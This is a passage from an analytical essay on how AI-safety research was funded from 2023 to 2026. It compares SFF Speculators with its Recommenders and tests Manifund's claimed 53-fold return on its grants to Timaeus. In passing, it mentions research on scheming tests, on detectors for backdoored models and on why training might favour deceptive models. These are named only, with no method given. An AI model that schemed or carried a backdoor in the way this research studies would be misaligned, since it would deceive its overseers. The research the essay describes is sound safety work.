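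The Recommenders recommended $690,000 for Payor, Wentworth and Lorell together, more than the $540,000 that Speculators had given these three individual theorists. Theory's share fell because recommendations for everybody else grew much faster. The round recommended about twice what Speculators had given the narrow group and almost five times what they had given all the other recipients.

One reason is that a theorist who works alone costs little to fund. A grant of $200,000 can cover such a person for a year or more, so a single Speculator can pay for most of the project and leave little for a later evaluator to fund. A policy institute with a large staff needs more than one Speculator's grant to cover a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) fits this explanation. The fund simulated how the Recommenders would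 have distributed another $15 million. Payor and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute would have received $40,000 each, while Timaeus would have received $450,000 and METR $1.21 million.

Timing and scale therefore explain part of the higher share in the Speculators' column. The timing has some value of its own. Speculators supplied 44% of what the narrow group stood to receive, compared with 22% for the round as a whole. Their grants are also much larger than Manifund's, where the median theory grant in the 2025 cycle was $15,000. If delegation helps long-horizon work anywhere in these records, it is probably here, where one or two people could give a mathematician most of a year's budget without waiting for a panel.

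The Speculators also made unusual grants outside theory. They gave $340,000 to the Vitalism Charity Project, which receives its money through a charity called Less Death. Including Ovelle Bio, they gave $645,000 to longevity and fertility, almost as much as the narrow group received excluding the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute.

### Where Speculators paid more than the round wanted

In seven cases the speculation grant was larger than the later recommendation:

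| Recipient | Speculation grant | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
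| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

These are the clearest cases of individuals funding something that the evaluators valued less. Alignment theory accounts for 27% of the excess, more than its share of speculation grants overall, but almost all of that went to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. The Center for AI Safety is one of the best-known organisations in the field and had little need for an individual to advocate for it.

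The institute had been on the same list in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $53,000 for it after Speculators had already given it $260,000. Over the two rounds it received $495,000, though the recommendations totaled $138,000. The table gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether one Speculator funded the institute again despite the Recommenders' low valuation or different Speculators chose it independently. If it was one person, the settlement formula probably reduced their budget after the 2024 round, and they gave again anyway. A staff-run funder would have been unlikely to give again after its own reviewers had valued the project at a fifth of the first grant.

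In the main round, the institute's whole recommendation came from the Freedom Track in 2024 and from the Main Track in 2025. At least one panel member wanted to fund it each year, but nobody on either panel wanted to give it nearly as much as the Speculators did.

The two columns aren't fully independent. Three recipients have recommendations that exactly equal their speculation grants, including the Millennium Project's $15,950. The Recommenders' other amounts are rounded to the nearest thousand, so someone seems to have set that recommendation to match money already paid. Speculators could therefore have gone beyond the evaluators in slightly more than seven cases.

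### Three people and two unusual programmes

Almost everything the Recommenders gave to unusual sciences came from one panel, the Freedom Track. It supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS Research, and $211,000 of the $220,000 for Topos. The track's theme was uses of AI that protect human freedom, but the fund notes that Recommenders crossed track boundaries substantially that year.

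| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 6 | 3 | 3 | none of its own |
| Total recommended | $14.97 million | $13.99 million | $1.80 million | $3.58 million |
| Narrow count | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Wide count | 6.0% | 20.4% | 0% | 9.6% |

In 2024, too, the Freedom Track gave a larger share of its money to grants in the wide count than the Main Track did, 12% compared with 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were on the Freedom Track in both years, along with one person the fund didn't name. The table doesn't divide a track's money among its members, so a single Recommender may have been responsible for PIBBSS's million dollars.

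How much such a person can direct depends on the funder. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the track's four largest recommendations alone, to MIRI, PIBBSS, the RAND Corporation and ACS Research, came to $4.0 million. Jaan Tallinn evidently deferred a great deal to the track's three members, who directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each member of the Main Track. That decision affected the wide count in the recommendations column as much as anyone's views on complex systems did.

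This also limits what comparing the two columns can show about delegation. Because the Recommenders don't vote, the main round is itself a kind of delegation, with more discussion and a larger pool of applicants. The simulated Recommender that averages everyone is the closest thing to a committee in the table. It gave 42% of its money to FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as one would expect of a method that rewards broad approval, and $3,000 in total to the four unusual-science programmes.

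But the average gave 9.6% of its money to the narrow group, a larger share than either the Main Track or the Freedom Track did. Most of the difference comes from a $147,000 grant to Eisenstat, without which the share is 5.4%, about the same as in the two tracks. Six of the nine narrow projects have support from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the average, so the theorists in this group had broad appeal on this panel. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were both on the Main Track. With evaluators like these, even averaging doesn't exclude alignment theory, and the champion rule mattered much more for PIBBSS and ACS Research. An ordinary panel of machine learning professors probably would not have been so receptive to either group.

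MIRI got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track, presumably because two of the Main Track's six judges worked at MIRI and couldn't evaluate it. Differences between tracks can come from conflicts of interest as well as from judges' preferences.

### Missing applicants and chosen judges

Like the 2024 list, the table leaves out applicants that the round didn't recommend, even if Speculators had funded them. At least four applicants that would have received part of an extra $15 million have no row in the main table. One of them, Manifold for Charity (the charity behind Manifund), would have received $580,000 of the next $5 million.

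The direction of the bias is unclear. If Speculators gave another $1 million to organisations that aren't listed, and none of it went to theory, the narrow share of speculation grants would be 10.3% instead of 11.7%. If $300,000 of it went to theory, the share would be 13.8%. Publishing these grants could help a fund show that its Speculators take risks, since the two groups disagreed most about them.

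In a small change from 2024 that favours theory, AFFINE's project on algorithm design received $79,000 without a speculation grant. No theory project had been funded without one the year before. But AFFINE's other project did have a speculation grant, so the Recommenders already had reason to know the group.

The Speculators are also far from a random sample of people who might hold such budgets, and several of the theorists they funded have institutional ties to them. Wentworth's and Lorell's grants go through Lightcone Infrastructure, which the Speculator Oliver Habryka runs. Half of Eisenstat's goes through MIRI, where Soares, another Speculator, is president. Receiving a grant on someone's behalf is mostly paperwork, and the fund doesn't publish who approved which grant. But these theorists didn't have to search among 40 strangers for one who liked mathematics. Speculators with different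 backgrounds, working under the same rules, might have put 2% of their money into theory.

### The rounds before and after

The same two counts can be made for two earlier rounds. In 2024 the narrow count includes the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, Eisenstat and the Alignment Research Center, and the wide count adds Timaeus, Topos, ACS Research and Simplex, which applies ideas from physics to neural networks. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 12 speculation grants, and the narrow count includes only one of them, $275,000 for Orthogonal, a small agent-foundations group.

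| Round | Speculation grants listed | Narrow count: Speculators / Recommenders | Wide count: Speculators / Recommenders | Speculation grants beyond recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $3.70 million | 7.4% / 0% | 9.9% / 7.1% | $1.73 million |
| 2024 | $4.84 million | 6.8% / 1.9% | 11.9% / 5.5% | $0.85 million |
| 2025 | $7.67 million | 11.7% / 5.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | $0.59 million |

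The Speculators lead on both counts in every round, which is better evidence than a single year's result. But the lead holds without its largest grant only in 2025. On the narrow count, the 2023 lead depends entirely on Orthogonal, and the 2024 lead disappears when the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is excluded, leaving shares of 1.4% and 1.6%.

The zero for 2023 is also misleading. Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka later replaced with Lightcone Commons, ran at the same time with many of the same applicants and much of Tallinn's money. It decided first, and the fund's Recommenders took its amounts into account to avoid paying twice. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, $266,000 for Payor and $100,400 for a researcher named Jha to work on agent foundations. If its grants count as part of the round, theory's share of the recommendations, narrowly defined, is about 5%. Orthogonal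 stood to receive $713,000 from its speculation grant and Lightspeed's first instalment, $220,000 more than the evaluators of both schemes had recommended in total.

The trend in the table's last column is clearer. The share of speculators' listed money that exceeded the Recommenders' recommendations fell from 47% in late 2023 to 18% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Speculators may have learned to anticipate the Recommenders, as the settlement formula encourages them to. A simpler explanation is that the main round grew, so fewer early grants turned out to be larger than the recommended amount. Its recommendations, excluding Lightspeed, totaled $9.16 million in late 2023, $19.01 million in 2024 and $34.33 million in 2025.

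The 2026 round could help separate these explanations. The fund planned to announce the main round's recommendations in September, but no table like the earlier ones seems to have appeared yet. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, it expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million through the three tracks, less than in 2025. Its estimates have often been low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that the first 2023 round distributed $21 million, against an estimate of $10 million. If the 2026 total falls and the Speculators' excess stays near 8%, they have probably become better at predicting the panel, and theorists whom the panel dislikes will have fewer people to ask for funding.

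## Individual grants followed to their outcomes

Manifund (2026) calculated that if its regrantors' $143,000 for Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost so far. Testing this claim requires tracing all of Timaeus's funding from the first payment, including money from other funders.

### Timaeus, from proposal to merger

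In mid-2023 Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and two colleagues asked for six months' funding to test whether an idea of Murfet's was worth pursuing. They thought that a neural network acquires much of its inner structure in abrupt steps during training, called phase transitions, and that singular learning theory could help detect them. Researchers who saw a dangerous structure forming might then be able to stop it. Their project, Timaeus, was clearly heterodox for its time, but it was barely long-horizon, because their Manifund proposal expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

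They had no other funding for the project, though they had already sent similar, broader applications to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The first payment in Manifund's record, $100,000, must be Evan Hubinger's, since he gave first and gave the most. Hubinger alone therefore directed about 70% of the money the project received from regrantors.

When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, its two advisers were Hubinger and David Dalrymple. Dalrymple was a Speculator, but no Speculator gave Timaeus a grant in that round. Timaeus said it could use another $500,000, and Jaan Tallinn's money soon covered most of that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $426,000 in its main round, on top of $29,400 from Lightspeed.

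The research supported part of the original idea. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus' 2024 request for more money, describes a measure called the local learning coefficient, which estimates how much someone can disturb a network's weights before its behaviour changes meaningfully. Using it, Timaeus found real phase transitions in very small models. Larger models didn't make the same sharp jumps, but the measure could still detect stages in their training, including some in which the usual measure of training error hardly changed. Timaeus had not finished one task from the original proposal, sorting a network's weights by their role in each transition.

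Timaeus received money from a staff-run funder in January 2025, 17 months after its first regrant. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), and Manifund reports another $2 million later that year. In June 2026 Timaeus's researchers joined the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, which launched as Sequent.

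Resolution announced Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution gets $108 million as a base and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

### The 53x calculation

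Manifund's arithmetic takes three steps:

```
Timaeus's part of the grant  = 20% x $160 million      = $32 million
growth since 2023            = $32 million / $599,700  = 53
value of the regrants        = 53 x $143,000           = $7.6 million
```

The $599,700 is everything Manifund counts as raised by Timaeus in 2023, about $145,000 through Manifund's site and $455,000 from Tallinn's side. Manifund says it assumes that all donations in one year form a single funding round and that Timaeus "sells" the same proportion of its impact each year. It compares the result with its whole budget, not just the cost of this grant. This correctly allows for having picked the best of 201 projects, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on the $7.6 million figure.

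Manifund calls its 20% share for Timaeus conservative, and it is if credit is divided by founder, since four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. That would give Timaeus $91 million. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had helped develop the standard method for training language models on human feedback. Timaeus deserves credit for the difference between the $160 million and what Coefficient Giving would have given Irving's team alone, and nobody outside the negotiations knows that difference. The regrants would still cover the whole programme's cost if Timaeus's share were 14%, but they would fall just short at 20% if only the $108 million base counted.

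The assumption about equal credit is weaker. Multiplying 53 by $599,700 gives $32 million, so the calculation credits the 2023 donors with Timaeus's entire share of the grant and leaves nothing for those who funded it in 2024 and 2025, including Coefficient Giving. When a company issues new shares to later investors, the early investors' stake shrinks. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each annual round, the 2023 donors would have held 80% × 80% × 80%, or about half, of their original stake after the 2026 round. The multiple would then be 27 and the regrants would be worth $3.9 million. Manifund's claim to have recovered its whole budget fails if each round sold more than about 12%.

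Treating 2023 as a single round is also unfair to the regrantors, who committed money before anyone else. If they had bought shares at half the price Tallinn paid a few months later, their stake would be worth $12.3 million instead of $7.6 million. Whether they deserve that discount depends on what would have happened without them. Tallinn's evaluators already had Timaeus's applications, and Richardson thought the later money would probably, though not certainly, have come anyway. The same evaluators were backing singular learning theory elsewhere. Lightspeed recommended $50,900 for a project called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably by Liam Carroll, who later worked with Timaeus. A Speculator had given $20,000 to the organisers of the summit where the research agenda took shape.

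On that evidence, the regrant probably let Timaeus start earlier, by months in Hoogland's account, and gave it some credibility with later funders. Both effects are hard to value, but neither justifies crediting the regrant with a quarter of Timaeus.

The remaining assumption is that later funding measures impact. Much of the rise in funding since 2023 has little to do with Timaeus. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that kept the same share of that spending would have grown about sixfold. Resolution's founders also argued for a large organisation partly because AI systems had become good enough at mathematics to help automate alignment theory, which no donor in 2023 was paying for. The $160 million may also have to last several years, whereas the $599,700 is one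 year's income.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer moves:

| Change to Manifund's method | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Timaeus by its share of the founders (4 of 7) | 152 | $21.8 million |
| None | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million base | 36 | $5.15 million |
| Let each later round take a fifth | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Divide by the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending since 2024 | 9 | $1.3 million |
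| Count only what Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus itself in 2025 | 5.8 | $0.8 million |

Every row shows a gain, so the grant was a good early bet judged by later fundraising. The lower rows are more believable than the top one because they either exclude the general growth in funding or value Timaeus separately from Irving's team. In those rows, the gain from the grant doesn't cover the cost of the programme.

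All of these figures measure what a funder was willing to spend. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how developers train frontier models. They described their own projects as bets "all of which could fail". Singular learning theory has produced papers, tools and followers, but it hasn't yet made a frontier model safer in any way an outsider could check.

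### Rob Long, Joseph Bloom and Apollo Research

The first payment matters more when nobody else is considering the application. In October 2023 Rob Long had professional contacts at leading labs and ideas for experiments on AI consciousness, but he wasn't sure whether to ask the labs for a desk and access to their models. Joel Becker thought this was "preposterous" and prompted him to ask for money. Long then received $7,200, which let him work for five weeks instead of applying for jobs.

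A year later Long founded Eleos AI, whose funders include Macroscopic and Longview. According to Manifund, Eleos carried out the first welfare evaluations that a developer officially commissioned for a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". The research was heterodox in 2023, when few funders paid for work on whether AI systems have interests of their own. But it wasn't alignment theory, and it wasn't long-horizon, because Long's experiments were ready to start.

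Eleos has raised more than $2 million. If nobody else paid Long that year, Becker's $7,200 grant has a multiple of about 280, five times Timaeus's. Ranking the two grants this way mostly rewards making a very small grant first. Still, there is a stronger case that Becker's grant made a difference than that the Timaeus grant did, because Long had no applications pending with other funders.

Joseph Bloom had worked as an independent researcher for six months when Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The grant paid for another six months, during which he released SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. The same two regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became a website for exploring interpretability results. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it.

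Neither grant was unorthodox or long-term. Interpretability was already a speciality of the laboratories that went on to use the tools. Other funding also soon followed. Lightspeed recommended $52,000 in the same year for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", apparently by the same Bloom, and Neuronpedia later received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and others. The grants went to capable people early and let them build things that a popular field needed. A donor could be very happy with that result, even though the work wasn't speculative.

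Apollo Research needed regrantors least. It had eight people when it launched in May 2023, and between August and December three regrantors (Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch) added $335,000 to the $2 million it already had. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists about $880,000 from Tallinn for Apollo in the second half of that year, including a $490,000 speculation grant.

Apollo has since grown to about 40 people and built early tests for scheming. Manifund estimates a tenfold return based on a roughly $20 million investment round in 2026, but the private investors may have been buying a commercial business. Open Philanthropy was already funding this kind of work when the regrantors joined in, so it was mainstream by then.

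### Theory grants that Manifund doesn't advertise

Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out, then chose the six for its list of hits from the top eight. Those six total about $741,000, or 15% of all the money regranted. Only Timaeus belongs in the wide count, and none of the six belongs in the narrow count.

A second grant to Timaeus is a useful comparison because the people and the theory were the same. In 2024 the group asked on Manifund for $670,000 to run four projects over eight months and received $80,680. Two years later Hoogland closed the project with a frank report. The tests meant to show whether a model had understood a task or merely memorised it contributed to a later paper funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, but his team never published the original study. They didn't build the detector for hidden "backdoor"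 behaviour, though someone else succeeded with a closely related method. The work on why training might favour deceptive models became a position paper and then a paper on steering what models learn, and the team never did the fourth project.

That is an ordinary outcome for an underfunded research plan, and probably closer to what a typical theory grant achieves than the outcome of the first grant. The ideas survived, some of them in other people's work, but it is hard to trace any single result to the regrantors' $80,680.

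It is too early to judge the research funded by Manifund's later theory grants, but the money can be traced. The acausal research team didn't withdraw its money until around June 2026, so the money could last into 2027. Redwood Research, the planned home for part of the project, now has two years of funding from Coefficient Giving. Ruthenis's funding is less secure, because his regrant would have run out by about July 2026 and Manifund's ledger shows no second one by the end of June.

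Early theory grants from Tallinn's side go back further and show what can happen over two or three years:

- Orthogonal had the largest commitment, $713,000 in 2023. It appears on neither the 2024 nor the 2025 list of recommendations, so it may have applied without success, found money elsewhere or stopped.
- James Payor had Lightspeed's support in 2023, wasn't on the 2024 list, and returned in 2025 with a large speculation grant. All of it was Tallinn's money.
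- Sam Eisenstat received recommendations in both 2024 and 2025. He now works at Resolution.
- Simplex had $45,000 from Speculators and a recommendation of $74,000 in the 2024 round. Resolution's founders name it among the theory groups that are expanding.

Eisenstat made the most surprising move, to Resolution. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists him as one of the team's five founding members, with Gillen, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical tradition, including work on what concepts are and when one agent should trust another. This work clearly belongs in the narrow count, and Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder, now pays for it.

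The team is working on a long horizon. Gillen thinks its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and he considers delaying the race a higher priority. He also wrote that joining wasn't an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Because Resolution was free to hire them, a staff-run funder paid for theorists who doubt much of the plan that persuaded it to give the money. Delegation contributed here too, though to an organisation rather than to individuals.

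This may not be a causal chain. Tallinn's Speculators helped keep Eisenstat in the field until Resolution existed, but several of his new colleagues already had long careers in alignment theory. The list above also includes one group that is expanding and one that has disappeared from the fund's tables, and four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

### After the first grant

The regrants in Manifund's success stories covered short periods. Long's lasted five weeks, and Bloom's and Timaeus's lasted about six months each. All three projects continued because funders with more money took over, and Timaeus's accounts show how close the timing was.

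In mid-2024 the group had 6.5 full-time staff and enough money to last until 1 January 2025. It had raised $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The regrants and small donations that followed came to 12% of what it requested. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $343,000, which would have covered about four months of the group's budget. Open Philanthropy's first grants are dated January 2025.

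Before the merger, Timaeus received about $4.5 million that can be attributed to a particular funder. Manifund's donors supplied about 5% of that, and their true share is lower because some grants have no published amount. Regrantors were important to Timaeus for its first few months and marginal after that.

Their scepticism was one reason. Adam Gleave admired how well Timaeus had executed its plans, but wrote in 2024 that he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach could work. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. He thought the team would notice if the approach was a dead end and move on to something useful. This is a reasonable basis for a modest grant but a poor one for five years of salaries. Even Gleave, who disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus, had more confidence in the team than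 in the theory.

The $670,000 request was also larger than any single pot Manifund had handed out in 2023, and dividing money among many regrantors makes requests that large harder to meet.

New institutional money has made the next step easier than it was in 2023. The UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, backed by governments, technology companies and philanthropists. A theorist with six months of promising results now has at least one more place to apply. It is less clear whether a purely mathematical programme with no results to show could get funded there.

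Commenters on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested that if a large funder later backs a project, part of its grant should repay the first donor, who could then fund somebody else. One commenter liked that small funders would then race to fund projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to support, instead of avoiding them. Manifund itself hopes for an impact market, in which early donors could have sold their share of the credit when Resolution formed and reinvested the proceeds.

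Either scheme would make small funders faster but probably more conventional. A donor who is repaid only when Coefficient Giving agrees has a strong incentive to predict what it likes. Orthogonal's backer, for example, would have got nothing back. Speculators already face this pressure from the next round's Recommenders, but Recommenders change and disagree, while in a market with one dominant buyer, funders would have to satisfy a single set of preferences.

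### Added research or an earlier start

The $160 million for Resolution is 31 times what Manifund's regrantors gave in total in the three years to mid-2026, and the base alone is 21 times as much. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than 65 times the regrantors' total. Resolution's base also includes a small regranting budget for outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. If that budget were 5% of the base, it would slightly exceed all of Manifund's regranting to date.

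Coefficient Giving also uses some of the same methods as regranting. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation, to help him set up an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its grantmakers are still employees choosing within one organisation's strategy, but fast decisions with few approvals are no longer unique to regranting.

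With a funder of this size willing to pay for alignment theory, a small grant may only bring forward work that would have found money later. The grant to Timaeus seems mostly to have let it start earlier. Tallinn's money was probably coming within months, and by the time Open Philanthropy decided, it could judge published results instead of a proposal. Early funding has some extra value for this reason, because a cautious funder can't evaluate research that nobody has paid for. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied about three-quarters of the money in 2023, so most of the credit for producing that evidence belongs to a different set of evaluators. They too worked under a rule that let one enthusiastic evaluator outweigh the others.

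Long's grant seems more likely to have funded work that would not otherwise have been done. Without it, he might have taken a job, and the evaluations that Eleos later did for Anthropic might have gone to somebody else or not happened. Eisenstat's case is in between. Several theorists in his tradition found a well-funded place to work in 2026, but for at least two years before that he depended partly on Speculators and on a few Recommenders who liked his work.

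Manifund argues that an earlier start is valuable in itself. It cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, so starting a safety project three months sooner could matter a great deal. This is a good argument for funding Apollo's evaluations or Bloom's software, which people could use almost immediately, but a much weaker one for funding long-horizon theory. A ten-year programme will be late anyway if powerful AI arrives within a couple of years, and three months will hardly matter if it is decades away. Regrants help such a programme mainly when they keep someone working on it who would otherwise have left the field, which is the hardest outcome to show from any funder's records.
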